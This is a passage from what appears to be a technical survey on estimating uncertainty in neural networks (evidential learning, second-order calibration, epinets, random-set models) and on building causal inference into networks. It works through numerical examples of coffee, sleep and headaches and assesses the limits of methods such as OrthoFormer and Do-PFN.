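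Density uncertainty layers apply a similar idea throughout the network. Park and Blei start from Bayesian linear regression, where the variance of a prediction has a noise part and a part proportional to the energy of the input, E(x) = ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Here Σ is an estimate of the covariance of the training inputs, and a high energy means that x is improbable under a normal distribution fitted to them. Linear regression therefore becomes less certain about unusual inputs without any special design. To give deep networks the same property, Park and Blei attach such a distribution to every layer and use its energy to scale random noise:

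output = w·h + ε√E(h) + η

Here h is the layer's input, w is its ordinary weights, and ε and η are normal noise with variances γ and β, which the network learns by maximising an ELBO. The variance of the output is then γE(h) + β. The layer's model of its own inputs trains at the same time.

With a small network on CIFAR-10, this gave an ECE of 0.004, against 0.013 for the best of four other Bayesian methods. With a much larger network, the two were almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.011. After training on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the layers also did well at flagging house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.68 for the best alternative. That comparison somewhat favours the layers, because Park and Blei used the energy as their warning score but used only the highest predicted probability for the other methods.

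### A separate network for noise

When a network predicts a quantity, such as the strength of a material, it can also predict how noisy that quantity is. The traditional design outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input and trains both together by minimising, for each measured value y,

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

This joint training can fail in two ways. Suppose that a prediction misses by 2. With σ² = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to μ is 2. The network can lower the loss by raising σ² to 4, but this reduces the slope to 0.5 and so greatly weakens the correction to the mean. The model then represents its own error as noise in the data. The variance can also become too small. If the network reproduces a training value exactly, the loss falls without limit as σ² approaches zero.

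Yi and Bessa avoid this by training in three steps. They call the result a variance-estimation Bayesian neural network, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026:

1. An ordinary network learns the mean alone, with the variance held constant.
2. With the mean fixed, a second network learns the variance from the squared errors r = (y − μ)². If the noise is normal with variance s², these errors follow a Gamma distribution with mean s². The network predicts the two parameters of that distribution, and their ratio is the aleatoric variance.
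3. With that variance fixed, Bayesian inference over the weights of the mean network gives an updated mean and an epistemic variance, which is the spread of μ across sampled weights.

The total variance of a prediction is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The second and third steps can be repeated, although one repetition was enough in every dataset that Yi and Bessa tried. The third step can use any of the inference methods for weights, including dropout and ensembles. *Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) applies the same procedure to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

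Most datasets do not include the true noise level, so Yi and Bessa tested their method on simulated materials under deformation, where they knew it. With 50 training sequences, their method had a calibration error of 0.135, against 0.176 for joint training with the same Bayesian sampler. With 1,000 sequences, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.020 and 0.022. One round of the three steps took 230 seconds, and joint training took about 100. On real photographs of faces with several labels each, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time, which was still better than joint training.

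The second step also relies on the mean being close to the truth, since squared errors measure noise only in that case. Yi and Bessa assume this will hold as data accumulate. With limited data, the variance network's noise estimate may include the mean network's errors, or be too low if the mean network has overfitted.

Yi and Bessa cite *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) as evidence that no earlier method reliably separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An abstract for a talk by Bessa, posted on iMechanica in July 2026, described the three-step training as solving this problem. Yi and Bessa's own experiments are less conclusive, because when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, only the epistemic part should have risen, but the aleatoric part rose too.

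## Can training make a network state its ignorance truthfully?

Yi and Bessa could train a network to predict noise because squared errors served as training targets. A dataset contains no such targets for a model's ignorance. Several research groups have still tried to train networks to estimate their own ignorance directly, in one pass and without drawing many sets of weights. Such a network outputs a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over possible probability distributions. This should be narrow when the network's ignorance of the class probabilities is small and wide when it is large. The difficulty is finding a training loss that produces the correct width.

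### Evidence as an output

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the softmax at the end of a classifier. For each of K classes, the network outputs a number eₖ that cannot be negative, called the evidence. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, give the usual formulas:

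αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σ αₖ,  vacuity = K / S

The α's are the parameters of the distribution, and the average probability of class k is αₖ / S. Vacuity measures the ignorance that remains after the evidence is counted. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes outputs evidence (8, 0, 0). The parameters are (9, 1, 1) and S is 11, so the average probabilities are 82%, 9% and 9%, and the vacuity is 3/11, or 0.27. With no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1, 1), each class gets 33%, and the vacuity is 1. Evidence of (8, 8, 8) also gives each class 33%, but the vacuity is only 3/27, or 0.11. A softmax output would be the same in the last two cases, so it wouldn't distinguish having no information from having plenty of conflicting information.

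The evidence is meant to work like a count. A statistician who started from a flat Dirichlet distribution and then saw eight cats would also arrive at (9, 1, 1). But the network outputs whatever evidence lowers its training loss, without counting anything. One common loss is the log loss of the average probability. For a cat, (9, 1, 1) and (90, 10, 10) both give a loss of 0.20 because their average probabilities are the same, but the second has a vacuity of only 0.03. Since this loss does not determine the total evidence, designers add a regulariser that penalises evidence, usually a constant λ times the divergence from a flat distribution.

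Deep evidential regression applies the idea to predicting quantities. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Its prediction is γ, its estimate of the noise variance is β/(α − 1), and its epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that different settings of these numbers can produce the same predictive distribution. For example, with α = 2, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 3, β = 1.5 both give a total variance of 2. The first divides it into 1 for noise and 1 for ignorance, and the second into 1.5 and 0.5. No measurement can distinguish the two settings, so the division depends on the regulariser and on where training started.

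### Ignorance that does not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that under many evidential losses it does not. They studied several popular losses for classification that turn out to be equivalent. Each averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution and adds λ times the divergence from the flat one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output is

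α = (1, …, 1) + (1/λ) × (true class probabilities)

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. If λ = 1/8, the target is (9, 1, 1) for a picture that is clearly a cat and (5, 5, 1) for one that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Both targets add up to 11, so the vacuity is 3/11 in each case. Setting λ to 1/80 would lower it to 3/83 without any new training data.

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy on new images rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, a setting the engineer chooses, even though the noise it is supposed to measure does not depend on λ.

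Jürgens and colleagues instead asked how much an ordinary network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on a new training set of the same size. A truthful second-order prediction should match this spread, which they call the reference distribution. In a simulation with two classes, they estimated it by drawing 100 training sets. The evidential networks' intervals differed considerably from it, especially where there were no training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude did not remove the difference. They describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training points as a whole. The network can give one input more uncertainty than another, but the absolute amounts have no meaning.

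### What evidential networks can still do

Relative uncertainty is enough for some purposes, such as flagging unfamiliar inputs. A detector only has to rank these as more uncertain than familiar ones, and evidential networks are often good at this. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend treating them as out-of-distribution detectors. When they trained on CIFAR-10, small values of λ gave the best detection. These values push the network to output a huge amount of evidence for familiar images, which helps separate them from others but does not accurately reflect how much the network has learned.

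Shen and colleagues also propose a fix. They train an ensemble of networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions. That spread shrinks as the amount of data grows, and so does the final network's uncertainty. This version was among the best at both flagging unfamiliar images and identifying errors. It is still fast at prediction time, but it requires training the whole ensemble first.

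Pandey and colleagues address a different fault, which affects the many evidential networks that use a ReLU to turn raw outputs into evidence. If every raw output for a training image is negative, the evidence is zero, and so is the slope of the loss. The network then learns nothing from the image, even though the image is correctly labelled and the network's own measure of uncertainty is at its maximum. In a test with only four handwritten digits, an evidential network learned only two, while an ordinary network learned all four.

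Their regulariser adds a term for the correct class that is strongest when vacuity is 1 and fades as evidence grows, so the gradient does not vanish when the network has no evidence. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from replacing the ReLU with an exponential function, which raised accuracy from 55.5% to 75.8%. Adding the regulariser raised it to 76.0%. The regulariser made much more difference when the penalty on evidence for wrong classes was strong. In one such run, accuracy was about 70% with the regulariser and 34.3% for the standard network. Yet the standard network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.016, compared with 0.264 with the regulariser, because for many images it gave the classes nearly equal probabilities and it was usually wrong. Pandey and colleagues call their work orthogonal to the question of whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and it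 does not affect the results of Shen and Jürgens.

### Why one outcome is not enough

This problem affects a broad class of losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) considered a learner who estimates the bias of a coin and reports a distribution over possible biases. If the loss is an ordinary score averaged over this distribution, the learner always minimises its expected loss by reporting complete certainty, however few tosses it has seen. With the Brier score, spreading a report around its average adds the variance of the spread to the expected loss. For a fair coin, reporting 50% with certainty gives an expected loss of 0.25, while reporting that every bias is equally likely gives 0.25 + 1/12 ≈ 0.33. A regulariser prevents this false certainty, but its strength determines how much uncertainty the learner reports. Shen and colleagues found an error in the 2022 proofs, which take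 the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to be 0 when it should be minus infinity. Their own theorem supports the same criticism with a different argument.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any loss could do for second-order predictions what proper scoring rules do for ordinary ones. They concluded that there seems to be none, for either classes or quantities. The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Suppose that one forecaster knows a coin is fair, while another has no idea of its bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 1/2. If a loss L compares a report R with one toss, the expected loss for either forecaster is

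½ L(R, heads) + ½ L(R, tails)

Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, while another has no idea of its bias and gives heads an average probability of one half. The expected loss of a report about a single toss depends on a forecaster's beliefs only through the average probability of each outcome, so every report has the same expected loss for both forecasters. No loss can therefore make "certainly fair" the single best report for the first and "no idea" the single best report for the second. The same holds for any number of classes. More tosses do not help if the loss scores each one separately, because five heads in ten then lead to the same best report as 50,000 in 100,000.

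The word "seems" is there because the theorems cover two broad kinds of loss, not every possible kind. The argument about the two forecasters isn't limited to those kinds, but it rules out only losses that make the truth the single best report. Under other losses, such as the Brier score of the average probability, the truth ties for best, although a theorem in the 2023 paper, as stated, excludes that example. Such a loss doesn't help, because it gives the certain report and the ignorant report the same score.

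Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of suitable data. An ordinary forecast is a probability, which can be tested against outcomes. But a second-order forecast is a distribution over probabilities, so testing it would require observed probabilities, which nobody has. They infer that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. This is consistent with Bayesian neural networks, which place distributions on their weights and report uncertainty that depends partly on an assumption the designer made before seeing any data.

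### Asking twice

One way around the problem is to change the data instead of the loss. Suppose a bag contains coins with every possible bias, equally represented, and a model cannot tell them apart. The model should give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss, just as it would for a fair coin. On two tosses of the same coin, a fair coin gives two heads with probability 1/4, but a coin from the bag does so with probability 1/3, the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, where p is the coin's probability of heads. The extra double heads come from the coins biased towards heads, and they reveal the model's ignorance of each coin's bias.

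Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, one after the other. While predicting the second answer, the model can see the first. An expert who already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from looking, but a model that lacks information can improve its guess. They therefore measure the variance around the model's stated probability by how much the first answer changes the prediction of the second:

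V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y without help, and p(y | y) is the probability that the second answer is y when the first was y. For a fair coin, both are 1/2, so V is zero. For a coin from the bag, a first head raises the probability of a second to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so V = ½ × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of the biases in the bag.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this works in general. They call a model second-order calibrated if its stated probabilities and variances match the average and spread of the true probabilities across inputs it does not distinguish. A model calibrated on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated, and every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one such pair model. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule for pairs too, ordinary training on pairs pushes towards this kind of calibration. The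 argument about the two forecasters no longer applies, because the forecasters disagree about the probability of two heads.

The variance V also limits how often a calibrated model's stated probability can be far from the true one. The two differ by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. With V = 0.0001, at least 95% of true probabilities are within 0.045 of the stated ones. With V = 1/12, the 95% bound is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, as expected when the model has no information about the bias.

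Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by more than 50 people. The share of people choosing each label closely estimates its true probability, so the researchers could check the model's variance against its actual squared error. They trained the other methods on the same two labels per image but treated them as separate examples. The table includes SNGP, the distance-aware design described earlier, and the epinet, which adds a small network with a random input. The error in the uncertainty is the average gap between the predicted and actual squared error over groups of predictions, summed over classes. For the harder task, the researchers scrambled the centre of each image and added classes to make the labels more random.

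| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Error in the uncertainty | The same, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

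Most of the other methods gave probabilities that were much too confident. The ensemble predicted the same squared error on both tasks, although its actual error was almost three times as large on the harder one. The evidential network did worst, partly because it fitted the labels badly. With only 5,000 images for training and validation, pair prediction sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers had to add a small penalty against them.

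They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to make true statements about the digits of π. A correct reply about digit 24 could name the digit, spell it or mention that it is even, so any one reply has a low probability even when the model knows the digit. The ratio p(y) / p(y | y) corrects for this by dividing the reply's probability by its probability after the model has seen that reply. The ratio is 1 if the model knows how likely the reply is and lower if seeing the reply first would have helped. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio. In tests on the first 3,000 digits, the share was usually a little below this limit. A calibrated model's ratio cannot exceed 1, but some ratios did, and for a few malformed sentences they reached 10,000 or more. Filtering by how far the ratio was from 1 still removed false statements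 at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement among several samples.

The same method helped with decisions in a small grid game. Experts demonstrated routes to a goal on a map with a frozen lake. They always knew which part of the lake was unsafe, but the model could see that part only half the time. When the unsafe part was hidden, filtering by the ratio rejected the shortcuts across the lake and kept the safe paths around it.

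### More than two labels

Two answers reveal the average and the spread of the true probabilities, but not the whole distribution. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea to any number of labels. Their example is a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half of the bones may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. These two situations look identical with one label per scan, but if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the scans in the first situation and on none in the second.

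A second-order prediction is higher-order calibrated if it matches the mixture of true probabilities among all the inputs that receive the same prediction. The correct output puts all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the aleatoric uncertainty computed from such a prediction equals the true noise, averaged over those inputs. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the model's failure to tell those inputs apart. Unlike the usual guarantees for Bayesian models, this result holds even if the model cannot represent the true relationship.

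With k labels per input, a model can learn the first k moments of the mixture (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on), and the error in its approximation to the full mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough to measure noise as 4p(1 − p), the Brier version of entropy, which for the X-rays is twice the rate at which two doctors disagree. Shannon entropy, the measure used to split the uncertainty of ensembles, requires more labels.

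Engineers can build in this kind of calibration by training on groups of labels, as Johnson and colleagues do, or add it afterwards. To add it afterwards, they sort inputs into groups by the finished classifier's predictions and record how often each combination of labels occurs in each group. Under a theorem by Ahdritz and colleagues, about 1,000 scans per group are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability when there are two classes and two doctors. With ten classes, about 8,200 are enough. When there are many classes, the required sample grows quickly with the number of labels per input.

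Both methods depend on repeated labels, which do not exist for many tasks. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. The labels also have to be independent. If the second doctor has read the first one's diagnosis, the two will agree more often, and this would look like ignorance on the model's part. Engineers who train a small model on a large model's answers can generate as many labels as they want, but the small model then learns how well it knows the large model's answers, which may be wrong. The guarantees are also averages over inputs like those in the training data, so they do not cover distribution shift.

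### Epinets

Repeated labels are not the only way to use joint predictions. Osband and colleagues designed the epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) as a small addition to an ordinary network. To make a prediction, the combined model goes through these steps:

1. The ordinary network turns the input into features and logits.
2. A random number generator draws an index z, usually a short list of normally distributed numbers.
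3. A prior network with fixed random weights turns z and the input into a correction to the logits. Training never changes these weights.
4. A learned network receives z and the features and produces another correction.
5. The model adds both corrections to the original logits and applies softmax.

Training draws many values of z and adjusts the learned network so that the predictions fit the data for all of them. Near the training examples, the learned network comes to cancel the variation from the prior network. Elsewhere the data don't force this cancellation, so the predictions change with z. Each value of z acts like one member of an ensemble, but a new member requires only another pass through two small networks.

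Osband and colleagues test whether the variation represents ignorance by asking for joint predictions on several inputs. The model keeps z fixed while it multiplies the probabilities of the labels, then averages the products over many values of z. Suppose two photographs show the same unfamiliar animal. If half of the values of z give "cat" a probability of 90% for both photographs, and the other half give it 10%, the joint probability of two cats is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. A model that gave "cat" 50% for each photograph regardless of z would put the joint probability at 0.25. For either photograph alone, both models give "cat" 50%, but only the first represents that the two photographs probably have the same label. Log loss on the joint prediction can distinguish the models for the same reason that two tosses can distinguish the coins. Osband and colleagues reported that an epinet outperformed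 ensembles of hundreds of networks on this kind of test, with far less computation.

Joint prediction is used to test the epinet, however, and the epinet learns from single labels. How much its predictions vary away from the data depends on the prior network, whose size and scale the designer chooses. Bengs and colleagues expected a prior to play this role. The designer's choice does not always suit the task. On CIFAR-10H, as the table shows, the epinet predicted a squared error about a fifth as large as its actual one.

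### Belief in sets of classes

Random-set neural networks, which Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues developed, express ignorance by assigning belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, without using a distribution over distributions. Suppose a network puts a weight of 0.5 on {cat}, 0.3 on {dog, fox} and 0.2 on {cat, dog, fox}. The weight on {dog, fox} means that the evidence favours one of the two without indicating which. The probability of "cat" then lies between 0.5, the weight on {cat} alone, and 0.7, the total weight on sets that include "cat". For "fox" the range is 0 to 0.5. If the user needs a single probability, the model divides each weight equally among the classes in its set, which gives 57% for "cat" and 22% for each of the others. An evidential network can put weight only on single classes and on the set of all classes, so it can't single out {dog, fox}. For example,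 evidence of (8, 0, 0) corresponds to a weight of 8/11 on {cat} and 3/11 on the set of all three classes.

Ten classes form 1,023 possible sets, so the designers keep only the single classes and a limited number of larger sets, chosen by grouping classes that look alike. In training, the target is 1 for each set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. With unlimited data, the best belief in {dog, fox} is therefore the probability of a dog plus the probability of a fox, which leaves no weight for the set as a whole. It is reasonable for ignorance to disappear in that limit, but with limited data the loss does not require the weight on larger sets to match how much the network has yet to learn. Only tests can show whether it does.

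Mubashar and colleagues applied the design to text in *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025). A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has far too many possible sets to consider, so they grouped tokens with similar internal representations and let the model assign belief to a limited number of groups. They tested this on two question-answering datasets with Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2, all small by current standards. The modified models answered more questions correctly than the originals, and the width of their probability ranges gave some indication of when an answer was made up. They could not have trained on pairs instead, because most passages of any length appear only once in ordinary text, with a single continuation.

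## How can cause and effect be built into a network?

A network can accurately represent its uncertainty about everything it might observe and still be wrong about what an action would do. Barometer readings can forecast rain well, but pushing the needle down will not cause it. A small numerical example shows how large such an error can be and what a designer must supply to correct it.

### Seeing and doing

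Let Z be 1 if a person slept badly, X be 1 if the person drank coffee, and Y be 1 if the person got a headache. Suppose half of all people sleep badly. Of those, 90% drink coffee, compared with 10% of the rest. 80% of bad sleepers and 20% of good sleepers get a headache, whether or not they drink coffee.

Since bad and good sleepers are equally common, 90% of coffee drinkers slept badly. Observing that someone drank coffee therefore gives

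P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The same calculation gives 0.26 for people who did not drink coffee. A network trained to predict headaches from coffee would learn these two probabilities and be perfectly calibrated, although coffee has no effect on headaches.

Now suppose that an experimenter makes everyone drink coffee. This removes the equation for X, so drinking coffee no longer reveals anything about sleep, and only half of the coffee drinkers slept badly. The equation for headaches stays the same. The average over good and bad sleepers therefore has to use P(z), their share of the whole population, in place of P(z | x), their share among people who chose coffee:

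P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the back-door formula. It removes the association that comes through the arrow from sleep to coffee. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) sets out the conditions for using it. Among people with the same z, nothing else may influence both the treatment and the outcome. Each such group must include some people with the treatment and some without. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who receives it. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that nobody can test the first condition from the data.

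### The causal hierarchy theorem

The formula also depends on which way the arrows point. In the example, bad sleep came first and led people to coffee. Suppose instead that coffee comes first and keeps people awake. Half of people drink coffee, and 90% of coffee drinkers sleep badly, compared with 10% of everyone else. Bad sleep causes headaches as before. Each combination of coffee, sleep and headaches is exactly as common in this coffee-first world as in the sleep-first one. For example, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of people in both worlds drink coffee, sleep badly and have headaches. But if everyone in the coffee-first world were made to drink coffee, the probability of a headache would be 0.74, while the back-door formula would still return 0.5.

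A network could not determine which world produced the records of these three variables, however many records it had. The fact that people slept before they drank their coffee would settle the question, but someone has to supply it.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this is the normal situation. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three layers of questions, which are about seeing, doing and imagining. What a symptom indicates about a disease is a question about seeing, and whether an aspirin will cure a headache is one about doing. Whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it is a question about imagining, also called a counterfactual question. The causal hierarchy theorem holds that, for almost every structural causal model, another model gives the same answers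 in one layer and different answers in a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states formally that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of every possible intervention. Experiments sometimes determine the counterfactuals, for instance when a system is fully deterministic.

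A larger network does not get around this, even though networks can approximate any function, as Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They prove that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some network-based model matches all of its observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But training on observations cannot distinguish that model from the many others that fit equally well. In the coffee example, a network wired for the sleep-first world and one wired for the coffee-first world would reach the same log loss. Because the limit comes from the data, a designer has to add either experimental data or assumptions.

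### One network per variable

Xia and colleagues build in causal assumptions through the way they connect several small networks. In their neural causal model, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has its own network, which takes as input the values of the variable's direct causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. If the designer suspects that two variables have an unmeasured common cause, their networks share one of the random numbers. To simulate an intervention, the user replaces one variable's network with a constant and runs the rest unchanged.

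Even with a correct graph, the data may not determine the answer. Suppose nobody recorded sleep, so the graph has an arrow from coffee to headaches and an unmeasured common cause of both. Of the half who drank coffee, 74% got headaches. The data do not show how coffee would have affected the other half, so their headache rate with coffee could be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability of a headache if everyone drank coffee could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 to 0.37 + 0.5 = 0.87.

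Xia and colleagues turn this into a test. They train two copies of the model, both of which have to fit the observations. One copy also pushes the answer to the causal question as high as it can, by minimising

average of −log P(observation) − λ log P(y | do(x))

The other copy is trained to push the answer down, with log(1 − P(y | do(x))) as the last term. The weight λ falls during training, so fitting the data becomes the main objective. If both copies end with the same answer, the graph and the data determine it, and the question is identifiable. The question is not identifiable if the answers end far apart, such as at 0.37 and 0.87. With sleep records and the sleep-first graph, both copies would end at 0.5. Xia and colleagues prove that the test is always right given unlimited data and perfect training.

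In practice they had to choose a threshold for how close the copies must be. They tried the test on eight small graphs, four of which make the effect identifiable. The gap between the copies slowly shrank to zero in those four, but grew quickly and stayed large in the others. They also fitted a generative network without the graph and used its P(y | x) as the answer. This network fitted the observations better with more data, but it got the effect right in only one of the four identifiable cases, the one where P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)).

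The published training procedure sums probabilities over every combination of values, and 20 yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. A more basic problem is that the test assumes the graph is correct. If a designer gave it the sleep-first graph and data from the coffee-first world, every copy would give 0.5 and the test would pass, though the true answer is 0.74. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the method to counterfactual questions and to mixtures of observational and experimental data, but it still depends on the graph it is given.

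### Modules without a graph

When nobody can draw the causal graph, a designer can make the weaker assumption that the world consists of separate mechanisms that work mostly independently. An intervention then changes only one mechanism. If each part of a network corresponded to one mechanism, the network could adapt to an intervention by changing only the corresponding part.

Goyal and colleagues built this assumption into a recurrent network in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). In their example, the Earth's gravity acts on two moving balls and each ball pulls very weakly on the other, but one can model their motions almost separately. The network has several modules, each with its own weights and memory. At every time step, the modules compete through attention for access to the input. The few that win update their memories and can read from the other modules, while the rest leave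 theirs unchanged.

The training loss rewards prediction and does not require a module to match a real mechanism. A module that handles half of one ball's motion and half of the other's may predict just as well as one that handles a single ball. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal and colleagues generated data from rules they had chosen, so they could measure how far each module specialised in a rule of its own and how often training collapsed onto a few modules and left the others idle. Specialisation improved performance a lot when a task had many rules, but not much when it had few. Standard modular systems often failed to specialise enough to benefit. The same doubt applies to the mixture-of-experts layers in large language models, whose gains may come from easier training rather than from specialised experts.

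Modularity is therefore a much weaker constraint than a graph. It requires mechanisms to be separate but does not specify which variable causes which, so a modular network trained on passive observations could fit the coffee data equally well in either world.

### Instruments inside a transformer

Economists use instrumental variables to estimate effects despite an unmeasured common cause. An instrumental variable changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no cause with the outcome. Suppose a café hands out coupons at random, and they raise coffee drinking by 20 percentage points. In the sleep-first world, headaches would stay as common as before. In the coffee-first world, where coffee raises the probability of a headache by 48 points, from 0.26 to 0.74, headaches would rise by about 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 points. Dividing the change in headaches by the change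 in coffee drinking recovers the effect. This requires a further assumption about the form of the effect, for example that it is the same for everyone. Without such an assumption, an instrument only narrows the effect to a range. The instrumental-variable graph was one of the four that Xia and colleagues' test correctly marked as unidentifiable.

Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, puts this method inside the blocks of a transformer. The theory treats each number in the model's internal state h as a sequence in which every value depends on the one before:

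hₜ = w hₜ₋₁ + εₜ,  εₜ = cUₜ + ηₜ,  Uₜ = ρUₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Here w is the causal effect of one step on the next, U is a hidden influence, such as a writer's style, and ρ is the degree to which U persists from step to step. The terms η and ν are fresh noise. Because U affects both hₜ₋₁ and hₜ, ordinary regression of hₜ on hₜ₋₁ mixes U's influence into the estimate of w.

OrthoFormer uses the state k steps back, hₜ₋ₖ, as the instrument. An attention mask lets position t draw only on positions at least k steps earlier. A small first network predicts the recent state from this older context, and the residual, the part it fails to predict, should contain the hidden influence. A second network takes the prediction, the residual and the instrument, and predicts the target. During training, OrthoFormer blocks the second network's error signal from reaching the first through the residual. Otherwise the first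 network would adjust its output to help the final prediction, and the residual would no longer isolate the hidden influence.

Luo assumes that the distortion comes from hidden common causes, that the process is statistically stable over time, that the error splits into a part that the residual captures and a remainder, and that the instrument is approximately valid. The last assumption is the weakest, because the instrument is an old state that shares the hidden influence U with the present, so it is never fully valid. Its covariance with the error is proportional to ρᵏ, which at k = 6 is 0.02 for ρ = 0.5 but 0.74 for ρ = 0.95.

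According to Luo, the remaining bias also shrinks like ρᵏ and is smaller than that of ordinary regression at every lag from two up. This cannot be true in general. The bias of the standard instrumental-variable estimate is

Cov(hₜ₋ₖ, εₜ) / Cov(hₜ₋ₖ, hₜ₋₁)

and the denominator shrinks with k as well. With w = 0.5, ρ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and noise variances of 1, ordinary regression overestimates w by 0.06, while the instrument overestimates it by 0.09 at k = 2 and 0.14 at k = 3. The method helps when the hidden influence fades faster than the state itself, and it can do harm when the influence lasts longer.

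The experiments used only the simulated process in the equations above. The bias fell as the lag grew, and OrthoFormer had lower error than ordinary regression when ρ changed between training and testing. A statistical check found no sign that the instrument was invalid, but the simulated instrument is known to be slightly invalid, so this mainly shows that the check can miss such a fault. The most useful result was that letting the error signal through to the first network improved the predictions but spoiled the causal estimate. Choosing between the two versions by prediction loss would therefore have selected the one with the worse causal estimate. Luo describes tests on real data as the most important next step, and offers the proofs and full result tables only on request.

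### Learning from simulated worlds

A neural causal model needs someone to draw a graph for each new problem, and instrumental-variable methods need a valid instrument. A newer approach trains one network on millions of simulated problems and then applies it to new data without further training. It extends prior-data fitted networks, transformers that take a whole table of examples as input and predict the missing entries of new rows. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, changed what the network has to predict. Each training step goes as follows:

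1. A program draws a random structural causal model, with its own graph, equations and noise.
2. It generates a table of passive observations from the model.
3. It sets the treatment variable to 0 or 1 from outside and records the outcomes.
4. The network receives the table of observations and has to predict the outcomes of the interventions, with log loss as the penalty.

The simulator can produce as many interventions as it likes, which gets around the lack of experimental data, but the hierarchy theorem still applies to the table that a user supplies. The best possible output is an average over causal models, weighted by how well each explains the table D:

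p(y | do(x), D) = ∫ p(y | do(x), ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ

where ψ stands for a causal model. If the simulator produced the sleep-first and coffee-first worlds equally often, the best answer to the coffee question would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.62. This is wrong in both worlds, and a larger table would not change it, because both explain the data equally well. The designer's assumptions are now in the simulator instead of in a graph.

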